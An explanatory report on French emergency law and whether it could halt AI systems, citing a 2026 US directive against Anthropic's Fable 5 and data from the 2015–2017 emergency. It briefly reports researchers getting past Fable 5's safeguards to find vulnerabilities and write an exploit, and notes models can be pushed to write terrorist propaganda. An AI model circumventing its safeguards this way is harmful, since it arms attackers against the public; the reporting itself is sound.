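# French emergency powers and the halting of AI systems: the state of emergency, the health emergency and Article 16

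## What would it mean for France to halt an AI system, and who could order it?

French law has several regimes that widen the state's powers in a crisis. The best known is the state of emergency, which rests on a law of 3 April 1955 and which governments have declared over war, riots and terrorist attacks. In March 2020 Parliament added a separate health state of emergency to deal with COVID-19. Article 16 of the Constitution lets the President take the measures that a grave crisis requires, including those that normally belong to Parliament. Under the courts' doctrine of exceptional circumstances, the administration may exceed its normal powers when no existing rule meets an urgent and very grave situation. The newest regime is the national security alert, which a law of 16 August 2026 added to the Defence Code.

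The state of emergency, the health emergency and Article 16 were not written for artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the government could still use one of them to stop an AI system depends on exactly what it wants to stop and who signs the order.

### Four things an order could stop

From here on, an AI halt means a binding state order that stops someone from offering, running or training an AI system, temporarily or permanently. A government request is not a halt, even if customers who lose access may not notice any difference from a ban, because the company can refuse it and there is no order for a court to annul. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported one such request: in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

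"AI system" needs splitting up too, because an order can aim at four quite different things.

The first target is public access to an online AI service. Most people use AI through such services, which send their requests to the provider's computers and return the answers. The state could order the provider to stop serving people in France, or order internet access companies to block the service. Either order would leave the model intact and available to users elsewhere.

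The second is the operation of a data centre, a building full of computers on which companies train and run models. Closing one cuts off every customer in the building, including those who have nothing to do with AI. Closing it also requires people who know the machines. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, one speaker called a data centre without documentation or skilled operators an empty shell, and asked which state body could operate, isolate, degrade or rebuild digital infrastructure if it failed.

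The third, narrower target is a particular training run (the long computation that produces a model) or a particular use inside a data centre. Such an order would stop one job and leave the rest of the data centre running. Finding the job is difficult because a company that rents out computers does not necessarily know what each tenant computes on them. The state would have to identify the run on its own or address its order to the tenant.

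The last case is model weights that have already been distributed. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines. Some developers, including the French company Mistral, publish weights for anyone to download. The state can order a website to remove such a file, but this does not affect copies people have already downloaded, and no central provider can shut those copies off.

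### The American order of June 2026

A US government directive from June 2026 illustrates these distinctions. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June the company received a directive to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

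This was formally an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models. The order concerned foreigners, and nothing in that wording required Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The shutdown was worldwide within hours, including in France.

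In the letter, Lutnick cited national security but gave no details of the concern. He relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the letter. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

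Most of the public detail on how alarming this was comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The company tested older and weaker models and reported that many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit. Mayer Brown, which had less at stake, thought the government's finding of risk had some factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' offensive capabilities. But the firm called it unprecedented to use that finding to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

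The halt ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted all the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the models became unavailable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). General access returned on 1 July. In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

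The order reached only the first of the four targets. Anthropic kept its weights, no data centre closed, and the letter did not tell anyone to stop training. The choice of target also caused most of the legal trouble. Export law is well suited to things that change hands, such as a file of weights, but a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The best argument on the other side is that access alone leaks part of what the weights contain, because somebody can put a huge number of questions to a model and train a rival on the answers, which is known as distillation. The essay argued that this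 was unpersuasive because export regulations already exempt compiled software from the "deemed export" rule, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic obeyed, but objected that a government that blocks unsafe models should do so through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process. French law requires something similar, and its requirements are fairly strict.

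### Who can sign what in France

France divides executive power between the President and the Prime Minister. Voters elect the President directly for a five-year term. The President appoints the Prime Minister, commands the armed forces and chairs the Council of Ministers, the regular meeting of the government. The Prime Minister directs the government's work, ensures that statutes are carried out and answers to the National Assembly, which can force the government to resign.

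Below them, the interior minister oversees the police and is the prefects' main superior. A prefect represents the state in one of France's roughly one hundred departments and signs most local orders in a crisis, such as curfews, bans on marches and building closures. If the state ever shut a data centre in a hurry, a prefect could plausibly sign the order.

These authorities issue different kinds of legal act, which are ranked under the Constitution. Statute (*loi*), which Parliament passes, ranks highest. A decree (*décret*) comes from the Prime Minister or the President and must respect statute. Ministers, prefects and mayors issue orders called *arrêtés*, which must respect both statutes and decrees. A decree in the Council of Ministers is one that the assembled government has first discussed. The President signs it and the Prime Minister countersigns, so neither can act alone, which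 matters most when they come from opposing parties. The law of 1955 requires such a decree to declare a state of emergency.

The most likely legal obstacle to halting an AI system by decree is that the measure may require a statute. Under Article 34 of the Constitution, only statute may set the rules on the fundamental guarantees that citizens enjoy in exercising their liberties. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which is still part of constitutional law, likewise allows only statute to set the limits of liberty. A halt would affect at least two liberties. In 1982 the Conseil constitutionnel derived a freedom of enterprise from the Declaration, which would cover a company that sells an AI service or runs a data centre. In 2009 it held that freedom of communication includes access to online services, which would cover the users.

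So a French minister who wanted to send a letter like Lutnick's would first have to find a statute authorizing it. French law treats national security as a reason for using a power, not as a power in itself. Milder measures also need a statute. The technology site Clubic pointed out in October that the state must go through Parliament even to impose cybersecurity duties on firms, and a bill to do so was still pending at the time.

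The rule has exceptions. Mayors, prefects and the Prime Minister can restrict liberties under their general power to protect public order, without a separate statute for each case, provided that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. It is unclear how far that power extends to AI, so a government with a choice would want a statute that expressly authorises the measure.

Two bodies with similar names oversee these powers. The Conseil d'État is the highest administrative court. It can annul or suspend a decree, and it hears appeals about prefects' orders, which lower administrative courts usually judge first. It is also the government's legal adviser and gives an opinion on every government bill before ministers adopt it. Only the Conseil constitutionnel can strike down a statute as unconstitutional. It reviews statutes before they take effect if the President, the Prime Minister,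 the head of either chamber or sixty members of one chamber refer them. It also reviews statutes already in force when a litigant raises a priority constitutional question and one of the two supreme courts passes it on.

Suppose a prefect orders a data centre to stop a training run, and the operator argues in the administrative court that the statute the prefect cited does not cover training runs. This is a challenge to the order, and the Conseil d'État has the last word on it. If the statute plainly covers training runs, the operator has to argue that Parliament had no right to grant such a power, and only the Conseil constitutionnel can accept that argument. Lawyers for an AI company would probably make both arguments at once.

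### The defence council of 14 October 2026

The question became less hypothetical on Wednesday 14 October 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron devoted a meeting of the Defence and National Security Council to AI. In this council the President meets a few ministers and senior military and security officials. The Élysée, the President's office, explained in a statement that morning that AI had become "a strategic field that raises major issues regarding national security and sovereignty", like space or nuclear energy, according to the English translation in Report's *Macron to convene Defense and National Security Council meeting on AI* (2026). The participants were to examine the security challenges of developing and using AI in the public and private sectors, and the state's priorities in France and Europe, according to the news agency EFE's report in Infobae, *Macron reúne un comité de defensa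 sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

Three nights earlier, hackers had broken into the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets and pushed temperatures up to 50 °C. The meeting had been scheduled for some time, and officials denied any link between it and the attack.

According to Clubic, the Defence Code tasks the council with setting the state's direction on matters such as nuclear deterrence, intelligence, economic security and the response to major crises. AI is not on that list, and the Élysée brought it in under national security. The council can only set a direction. If it decided that France should be able to switch off a dangerous model, no company would have to act until a statute, decree or *arrêté* followed. A French statute lets the nuclear safety authority suspend an installation that poses a grave and imminent risk, but the Élysée announced no such power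 over AI.

It has also not published any decision from the meeting. That is weak evidence that the council decided nothing, since its deliberations are secret. The government's public actions since then point in two directions.

On 9 November Macron brought together, partly by video link, the leaders of eight other states, the US Treasury Secretary and the heads of seven AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). The meeting produced a Paris Call on AI safety, in which the developers agreed to disclose known risks and provide mechanisms for interrupting their models, though with no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported. Such mechanisms would help a government that wanted to order a halt by ensuring that somebody could carry it out, but they do not give the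 government the authority to order one.

Ten days later, after a meeting with five ministers, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu called the threat of cyberattacks "particularly grave and unprecedented". He said AI speeds up and multiplies such attacks, but his press conference brought no new measures, according to Alliancy's *Menace cyber “grave et inédite”, Lecornu fait passer la protection de l’État*.

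Macron's recent proposals mostly aim to expand French AI. In a November video he proposed raising some €50 billion over five years to keep Mistral among the leading developers, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). In early December he called for "permanent acceleration" and said that more than 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity were already in the pipeline in France, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). The one restriction he proposed in the November video was that auditors should certify models meant for children and teenagers before release. That would be an ordinary sales rule, and the government would still have to use existing emergency law to respond to a sudden danger.

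## What does the 1955 state-of-emergency law allow?

Armed groups fighting for Algeria's independence began an insurrection in November 1954. France governed Algeria as part of its own territory and refused to call the fighting a war. The existing crisis regime, the state of siege, transfers police powers to the army. In April 1955 Edgar Faure's government instead had Parliament pass a law creating the state of emergency, which gives exceptional powers to civilian officials. *La légalité de crise* (2013), a textbook chapter, ranks the state of emergency a degree below the state of siege mainly because civilian officials hold these powers.

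The law itself declared the first emergency, in Algeria, for six months. An ordinance of 1960 then allowed the government to declare one by decree. Up to May 2024, France had used the regime on nine occasions:

| Start | Territory | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| April 1955 | Algeria | Insurrection for independence |
| May 1958 | Metropolitan France | Seizure of power in Algiers by settlers and army officers |
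| April 1961 | Metropolitan France | Attempted coup by generals in Algiers |
| January 1985 | New Caledonia | Violence over independence |
| October 1986 | Wallis and Futuna | Local unrest |
| October 1987 | Part of French Polynesia | Riots during a dock strike |
| November 2005 | Metropolitan France | Riots in the suburbs |
| November 2015 | Metropolitan France, then overseas departments | Terrorist attacks in Paris and Saint-Denis |
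| May 2024 | New Caledonia | Riots over a reform of voting rights |

All nine states of emergency were declared in response to political violence or unrest. No government has declared one over an earthquake, an industrial accident or a technical failure.

### How an emergency starts and ends

Article 1 of the *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (1955) allows the government to declare a state of emergency in response to either an imminent peril resulting from serious breaches of public order or events that amount to a public calamity "by their nature and gravity". This is the wording in force on 27 October 2025, as given in Légifrance's official online edition.

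A decree in the Council of Ministers declares the state of emergency and can take effect immediately. The Interior Ministry's *Décret n° 2015-1475 du 14 novembre 2015* (2015) took effect at midnight on the night of the Paris attacks. The Conseil d'État's *Les états d'urgence* (2021), a conference dossier, treats the decision to declare an emergency as eminently political and mainly the President's. Judges can review the decision, but they give the President wide discretion. In November 2005, the Conseil d'État's urgent-applications judge rejected a challenge to the emergency decree issued in response to the riots. Hyest (2005) annexed the order to his Senate report on extending that emergency.

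Under Article 2, one decree names the areas under emergency, and a further decree can fix zones inside them where the heavier powers apply. In November 2015, prefects throughout metropolitan France could use the movement bans of Article 5, but the *Décret n° 2015-1476 du 14 novembre 2015* (2015) at first allowed house arrest, closures, orders to surrender weapons and searches only in the municipalities of the Paris region.

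The emergency ends after twelve days unless Parliament extends it by statute. The statute must fix a duration, but the 1955 law sets no maximum. A constitutional amendment introduced in the Assemblée nationale would have capped each extension at four months. An extension also lapses fifteen clear days after the government resigns or the President dissolves the Assembly, which is how the Algerian emergency ended in December 1955. Under Article 14, all measures except the dissolution of groups end with the emergency, so the law could not support a permanent AI halt.

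### The powers, article by article

Under Article 5, a prefect can ban people or vehicles from moving about in places and at times the order specifies. This power is the legal basis for curfews. A prefect can also bar someone from all or part of a department if there are serious reasons to think the person's behaviour threatens public security and order. That order must have a time limit and cannot cover the person's own home. Prefects could once also set up protection or security zones and regulate who could stay in them. The law no longer includes this power, and the Conseil constitutionnel ruled an earlier version of it unconstitutional in January 2018.

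Article 6 allows the interior minister to put a person under house arrest on the same test of threatening behaviour. The minister can require the person to stay indoors for up to twelve hours a day, report to the police up to three times a day and hand over their passport. House arrest can last up to twelve months in total. After that, the minister can extend it by three months at a time.

Article 6-1 allows the government, by decree in the Council of Ministers, to dissolve associations and "de facto groups" that take part in acts seriously breaching public order, or that facilitate or incite such acts.

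Under Article 8, the interior minister or a prefect can temporarily close theatres, bars and meeting places of any kind, in particular places of worship where speakers incite violence or glorify terrorism. They can also ban meetings likely to cause disorder, and marches that the police do not have the means to secure. Article 9 allows them to order people to hand in weapons, including legally owned ones. Article 8-1, which allowed identity checks and searches of bags and vehicles, is no longer in force because the Conseil constitutionnel struck it down in December 2017.

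Article 10 adds the declaration of a state of emergency to the cases in which the state can use the Defence Code's requisition powers, under that code's conditions. The 1955 law does not list what officials may requisition or from whom, so whether they can requisition a data centre depends on the Defence Code.

The first part of Article 11 allows searches only if the decree or the extension statute expressly authorises them. Officials can then search any place, including a home, if there are serious reasons to think that someone whose behaviour is a threat goes there. They cannot search places that members of Parliament use for their mandate or the workplaces of lawyers, judges and journalists. During a search, officers can look at data on any computer they find and on other systems that computer can reach.

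If police searching a place find material about the threat, they can copy the data. They can seize the equipment only if they cannot make or finish the copy during the search. Nobody may access the copied data or seized equipment until an administrative judge, who has 48 hours to rule, authorises it. The police must return the equipment within fifteen days and destroy their copies within three months, although the judge can extend both periods.

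Breaking a movement ban or a closure order carries up to six months in prison and a fine of €7,500, which are modest penalties for a large company. In practice, officials' power to carry out a measure themselves matters more. The law allows ministers and prefects to use each of these powers but never requires them to, according to a 2005 committee report of the Assemblée nationale.

### From press control to Article 11 II

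Until 2015 the government could also activate a power to control the press and publications of every kind, radio broadcasts, films and plays. It did not do so in the emergencies of 2005 and 2015. The *Décret n° 2005-1386 du 8 novembre 2005* (2005) and its successor of 14 November 2015 activated only the part of Article 11 on searches.

On 18 November 2015 the interior minister tabled a bill, Cazeneuve (2015), *Projet de loi prorogeant l'application de la loi n° 55-385*, to extend the emergency and rework the 1955 law. The bill removed all media control from the law. The next day two groups of deputies proposed an identical new paragraph, which the Assembly adopted. That paragraph, now Article 11 II, allows the interior minister to take "any measure" to interrupt an online public communication service that provokes or glorifies terrorist acts.

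The two groups justified their amendments slightly differently. Schwartzenberg and Tourret (2015), in *Amendement n° 50 (Rect)*, observed that the old censorship had targeted the main media of the 1950s, while jihadists now relied on the internet. They wanted the minister to keep a power over sites that committed one offence, which a law of November 2014 had added to the Penal Code. Lagarde, Vigier and colleagues (2015), in *Amendement n° 57 (Rect)*, described their text as a partial restoration of media control, for websites and social networks. The Senate's law committee produced its report, Bas (2015), *Rapport n° 177*, that same day, and the law is dated 20 November.

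This history makes it hard to extend Article 11 II to other dangers. Parliament abolished a general power over all media and replaced it with a power over two kinds of terrorist content, so a court could hardly treat the omission of other dangers as an oversight. Parliament also left the minister free not to act. In July 2016 the Assembly voted down *Amendement n° 3* (Dive, Viala and colleagues, 2016), which proposed making interruption systematic.

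The limits of the 1955 law mattered in May 2024, when the government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during a state of emergency. According to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, if no statute covers the grounds for blocking a whole service, the government can block it only under the doctrine of exceptional circumstances.

### Would an AI crisis meet either trigger?

Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down hospital systems and card payments across several regions and is still spreading. The public-order trigger would probably apply. French administrative law includes public safety and public health in public order, and Article 1 does not require a crowd in the street. A small number of men carried out the November 2015 attacks, and there was no real doubt that their crimes were serious breaches of public order. The peril would also be imminent while the cyberattack continued.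 The October 2026 attack on supermarket refrigeration would be a much weaker case, because it is hard to see it as a peril on the scale of the nine earlier emergencies.

Whether "calamity" covers a cyberattack is more open to argument. The wording lists no causes, which supports including one. A hospital without power has the same problem whether a storm or a piece of software cut the supply. Souveraine.tech's *L'État hors la loi*, an essay on how the administration can go on issuing valid acts when its computers fail, argues that the legal cause of an outage sometimes matters less than its effect. It lists natural disasters, war and software faults with no attacker together. If that reasoning carries over to Article 1, "calamity" would cover an AI failure that nobody intended, which would be awkward to describe as a breach of public order.

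Article 1, however, refers to the nature of the events as well as their gravity, which would be unnecessary if severe damage were enough. In ordinary usage, a public calamity is a flood, an earthquake or an epidemic. A deliberate attack looks more like the public-order case, for which the drafters set separate conditions. Past practice does not support the broad reading either, since every emergency so far has followed violence or unrest. Parliament created a separate regime even for COVID-19, which was clearly a calamity.

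The COVID-19 argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the government had good reason to ask for a new law even if the old trigger fitted. In March 2020 it wanted to confine the whole population and organise medical supplies, and the 1955 law was poorly suited to either. So an attack that left the grid or the hospitals out of action for days would probably count as a calamity, and a careful government would cite both triggers in its decree. Neither trigger seems plausible for a service that is down for an afternoon.

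The 1955 law would not support a purely precautionary halt, however well founded the fear. If the security services believed a developer was two weeks away from finishing a model that could disable power grids, the peril might be imminent, but Article 1 requires it to result from serious breaches of public order, and there would have been none. A calamity requires actual events, so a forecast would not qualify on that ground either. The government's best argument would be that earlier attacks with similar tools are the breaches, and that the new model adds to an existing peril. It could cite Prime Minister Lecornu's warning about cyberattacks in November 2026. That argument might work in the middle of a wave of attacks.

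Once a state of emergency is in force, the government can use at least some of its measures against threats unrelated to the one that justified the declaration. The Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights association, recalls in *L'état d'urgence comme nouvelle normalité politique* (2022) that the state used the anti-terrorist emergency of 2015 to put environmental activists under house arrest before the COP21 climate summit. The Conseil d'État held that no rule required a link between the danger behind the declaration and the threat behind a house arrest. If an emergency were already in force because of riots, the interior minister could perhaps place somebody under house arrest over an AI threat that would never have justified the declaration. The minister would still be limited to the measures provided in the law.

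The government might also have less need to declare a state of emergency, because other powers are available. According to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, ordinary defence law already allows the state to carry out technical operations to neutralise computer attacks that gravely affect the economy or national security. This power does not require a declaration, but it is narrower than a power to halt AI systems because it only covers countering an attack in progress.

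### Would any of the powers stop an AI system?

Article 11 II is the only measure that targets online services as such. A chatbot on a public website plausibly counts as a "public communication service". A 2004 law defines online communication broadly, as a transmission of data that is made on individual request, is not private correspondence, and involves a two-way exchange. A provider could argue that a conversation with a chatbot is private correspondence, but this is not obviously a good argument, because there is no human correspondent. A model that a company supplies to a single business customer would be harder to describe as a service to the public.

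The content test is the bigger obstacle. A chatbot would meet it by urging users to commit attacks or praising past ones, but not by helping a user find software vulnerabilities or plan a poisoning. Such help could be far more dangerous than propaganda, but it is neither provocation nor glorification. Many models will write terrorist propaganda if a user tries hard enough to get round their safeguards, and it is unclear whether the service then "provokes" terrorism or only the user does. The minister's case would be much stronger with evidence that ordinary users received such material unprompted.

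If the test is met, "any measure" would seem to include ordering French internet access companies to block a foreign provider. The law restricts searches to the zones fixed by decree but does not repeat that restriction for online services. The power only covers interrupting the service, so the company could go on training the model.

Data centres do not fit the list well. Article 8 covers meeting places "of any kind", but a hall full of servers is not a meeting place. Even if a prefect closed the building on that basis, the order would only keep people out, and the machines would keep running under remote control. A movement ban around the site under Article 5 would not stop the machines directly either. It could keep out technicians and fuel deliveries, which would eventually cause something to fail. But the prefect may use that power only to prevent disorder, and French courts annul an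 order when an official uses a power for a purpose other than the one set by law.

Searches come closer to halting an AI system, though only as a side effect. A large data centre holds far more data than officers could copy in one visit, so they could in principle take away servers, which would stop whatever was running on them. The effect would be short-lived, because the judge has to authorise use of the material, the equipment normally goes back within fifteen days, and the operator could meanwhile restart a training run elsewhere from a saved copy. The officers would also need a suspect who frequents the site, and they could keep only what relates to that person's threatening behaviour. A search might therefore catch someone using rented machines for an attack, but it would be a poor way to stop a lawful developer whose model worried the government.

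Purpose is also the difficulty with requisitions, because a requisition normally gives the state the use of something it needs. *L'État hors la loi* discusses requisitioning computing capacity, hosting and specialist staff to restore public services after a digital crisis, and argues that the rules on such resources should be more precise. That kind of requisition would put a data centre to work for the state rather than shut it down. The state could requisition the building and leave the machines off, but it would have to explain what need that met. Article 10 alone does not settle whether that explanation would be valid under the Defence Code.

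The remaining powers are no easier to use against the provider itself, because they apply to individuals and groups. House arrest requires a person who lives in the zone and whose behaviour is threatening. An executive who kept a dangerous system running after repeated warnings might meet that test, but an autonomous AI agent cannot, because it is not a person. Confining a company's engineers would leave the computers on and might remove the only people able to shut them down safely. A firm whose model hackers use could be said to "facilitate" their attacks, but the power of dissolution covers associations and de facto groups, and a commercial company is neither on an ordinary reading of those words. If people have already downloaded the model weights, the police could search for them one suspect's home at a time.

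For the first twelve days, a government relying on the 1955 law alone could interrupt a chatbot that promoted terrorism, but could do little else to an AI system directly. It would then need Parliament to pass a statute extending the emergency. That statute could also add a power to suspend AI services or close data centres, subject to review by the Conseil constitutionnel. In November 2015, Parliament passed Cazeneuve's bill, including its new online power, in two days.

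## What did the emergency of 2015 to 2017 show about how such powers are used?

The bill that Parliament passed in those two days extended the state of emergency by three months. President François Hollande's government declared it within hours of the attacks of 13 November 2015. Parliament then extended it five more times, and it lasted until 1 November 2017. *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle parlementaire de l'état d'urgence*, by the deputies Raimbourg and Poisson (2016), traces the first four extensions for the Assemblée nationale's law committee. *Rapport sur le projet de loi prorogeant l'application de la loi*, by Didier Paris (2017) for the same committee, covers the last two.

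| Extension statute | Extended to | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | 25 February 2016 | The attacks of 13 November |
| 19 February 2016 | 25 May 2016 | Terrorist peril still imminent |
| 20 May 2016 | 25 July 2016 | Security at the Euro 2016 football tournament and the finish of the Tour de France |
| 21 July 2016 | 20 January 2017 | The Nice attack of 14 July |
| 19 December 2016 | 15 July 2017 | Risk of attacks during the 2017 election campaigns |
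| 11 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Continuing attacks, and time to pass a permanent counter-terrorism law |

The government expected the third extension to be the last. It ran for only two months, and Parliament left out the power to search. On 14 July 2016 Hollande said that he did not want to renew the emergency unless something serious happened. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The government asked for another three months. Parliament gave it six and restored the power to search, and the new statute took effect a week after the attack.

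After that, the reasons for extending the emergency had as much to do with the political timetable as with new attacks. The fifth extension covered the presidential and parliamentary campaigns. It also kept the emergency from lapsing when the government resigned, as French governments do after national elections. Emmanuel Macron, elected in May 2017, decided on the sixth after the Manchester bombing, and his government presented it as a stopgap until a permanent law could be passed.

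The legal test, an imminent peril, stayed the same throughout. The Conseil d'État advised on each of the last five bills and found every time that the peril persisted. Two years is a long time for a peril to stay imminent, and in practice the word had come to mean that another attack could happen at any time. The reasoning had some basis, since Didier Paris listed five attacks on soldiers or police in France between February and June 2017 alone.

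### How use fell after the first weeks

During the 2005 riots, prefects had mostly used the emergency to impose curfews. They ordered one search, and the interior minister put nobody under house arrest. In the first week of the emergency declared in November 2015, police carried out 890 searches. Raimbourg and Poisson counted over 2,000 by 30 November, more than half of the roughly 3,750 carried out by 25 May 2016. The pace had dropped below 30 a day by 20 December and never recovered, though it rose to about 20 a day for two weeks after the Nice attack. Between 22 December 2016 and 30 June 2017, police carried out only 161 searches, less than one a day, which brought the total to about 4,500.

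One reason for the decline is that the police had started with a list of places they had identified and, according to the government, had dealt with most of them by May 2016. Officials told the two deputies that the early searches were meant to unsettle radical circles, prevent follow-up attacks and check on people whom ordinary investigations might have missed.

The list was also uneven in quality. Slightly under half of the searches up to May 2016 drew at least partly on information from the intelligence services. Local police initiated nearly all the others, some of which openly concerned drugs or weapons offences. Searches that turned something up more often found drugs, weapons, cash or breaches of employment or immigration law than evidence of terrorism. In July 2016 the interior minister told prefects to concentrate on terrorism and violent radicalisation. That month, an order still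 targeted a man suspected of a gold-selling fraud who appeared to have posed on Facebook with a Kalashnikov-style rifle.

Of the roughly 3,750 searches up to 25 May 2016, 605 led to criminal proceedings, 36 of them for terrorism, or about one terrorism case per hundred searches. Between 21 July and 2 December 2016, another 65 searches led to proceedings, 25 of them for terrorism. The difference between the published totals gives roughly 600 searches in that period, so the rate had risen to about four per hundred. Better targeting probably explains part of the rise, but Parliament had also created new offences in June 2016, including regularly consulting terrorist websites. Of the 61 terrorism cases opened by December 2016, 41 concerned propaganda offences of this kind and 20 were investigations for terrorist conspiracy. The number of conspiracy investigations had reached 30 by mid-2017.

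House arrests followed a similar pattern. The interior minister signed 708 orders against 439 people, about half of them in the first three months or so. When the first extension ran out, some 268 orders were in force. The minister then had to sign a new order for anyone he wanted to keep under house arrest, and he signed only 72 over the next three months. On 30 June 2017, 62 people were still under house arrest, and 13 of them had spent more than a year under it in total, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan statistique de l’état d’urgence* (2017).

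The authorities closed 16 places of worship, 13 of which were still shut in mid-2017. They never used the 1955 law to dissolve an association or, up to June 2017, to block a website, probably because ordinary law already provided for both. This emergency therefore offers no precedent for using the emergency power over online services against a chatbot.

### How the Conseil constitutionnel reshaped the law

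Nobody referred the first four extension statutes to the Conseil constitutionnel before they took effect. The Conseil could then review them only when a litigant raised a priority constitutional question, usually after officials had already used the disputed power. It decided seven such questions on the 1955 law between December 2015 and June 2017.

The first ruling, on 22 December 2015, upheld house arrest but set limits. Confining someone at home for more than the statutory twelve hours a day would amount to a deprivation of liberty, for which the Constitution requires the protection of the ordinary courts. Each order also had to be proportionate to the reasons for the emergency. Orders had to be renewed whenever the emergency was extended, so the minister had to reconsider every case in February 2016.

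**Copying computer data.** The law of November 2015 let police copy any data they could reach from a computer found during a search. On 19 February 2016 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the power to search without a judge's prior approval but struck down the power to copy data, which it treated as equivalent to seizure. No judge had to authorise the copying or the later use of the data, even if the occupant objected and the police had found no offence. The police could also copy data that had nothing to do with the suspect. For these reasons the Conseil found that Parliament had failed to strike a fair balance between public order and privacy.

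Searches were much less useful without copying, which was one reason Parliament dropped them in May 2016. When it brought them back in July, it added the judge's authorisation that Article 11 now requires. Prefects had requested authorisation 80 times by 26 October 2016. Judges granted 70 requests in full and one in part and refused eight, and the prefect withdrew the remaining request.

The refusals show that judges wanted evidence from the search itself before they would let the police read a person's files. In Nancy, the search had found only two books about Islam, and the judge did not accept the man's earlier proceedings for glorifying terrorism as a reason to read his files. In Strasbourg, a folder named "Islam" containing files in Arabic was not enough either. Evidence of contact with people in the Syrian and Iraqi combat zones could be enough, even if the police had found nothing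 criminal.

On 2 December 2016 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the new procedure but objected that the law set no date for deleting copied data after the emergency if the data revealed a threat but no offence. The ruling took effect on 1 March 2017, and Parliament let the ordinary three-month limit apply.

In a search of an AI company, copying model weights from a server would presumably count as a seizure, as copying a suspect's files does under these rulings. The judge would then have to separate material linked to the threat from everything else, which would be simple enough for one customer's account but harder for a model used by millions of people.

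The extension statute of December 2016 capped house arrest at twelve months and required the minister to get permission from the urgent-applications judge of the Conseil d'État for each extension beyond the cap. On 16 March 2017 the Conseil constitutionnel struck down this permission procedure because the Conseil d'État might later have to rule, as the court of last resort, on a measure it had itself authorised.

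Although the decision was meant to protect impartial justice, it removed the requirement for a judge's prior permission and left the minister's power to extend house arrest in place, as the notes in Légifrance's edition of the law show. The Conseil constitutionnel instead set three conditions for an extension. The person's behaviour must pose a particularly serious threat, the administration must produce new or additional evidence, and it must take account of how long the person has already spent under house arrest and how strict the terms have been. The government later said that the fifteen or so people held for more than a year had brought 75 challenges, and that judges had upheld most of the measures.

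Other corrections came late. In September 2016 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that the old search provision, which had governed the 890 searches of the first week, was unconstitutional because it contained no conditions or safeguards. But it ruled that people prosecuted as a result of those searches could not use the decision to challenge their prosecution. In June 2017 it struck down the power to ban from an area anyone "seeking to obstruct" the authorities in any way. By then prefects had issued over 500 such bans, some against people expected at protests over a labour-law reform. The decisions against identity checks and protection zones came only after the emergency had ended, by which time prefects had signed more than 4,000 orders for identity checks and vehicle searches.

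### What the law of 30 October 2017 kept

Macron's government ended the emergency by moving parts of it into the Internal Security Code. The law of 30 October 2017 gave the authorities four powers to prevent terrorism without a declaration of emergency:

- Prefects can set up security perimeters around places or events exposed to a terrorist attack.
- They can close places of worship that incite violence or terrorism.
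- The interior minister can impose surveillance obligations on someone whose behaviour poses a particularly serious threat, such as reporting to the police and staying within a set area, which cannot be smaller than a municipality.
- Prefects can have premises searched, but only with prior permission from a judge of the ordinary courts.

Parliament first set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021. The law requires the government to keep Parliament informed about their use, and the law committee of the Assemblée nationale later questioned the interior minister on that basis.

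The permanent versions are narrower than the originals. Before the vote, Éric Ciotti, a deputy on the right, complained that searches requiring a judge's permission would have almost no practical value. Curfews, confinement at home and the emergency power over online services remained in the 1955 law. All four new powers require a link to terrorism, so they would not help a government stop an AI system for any other reason.

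### Was it useful, and did it drift?

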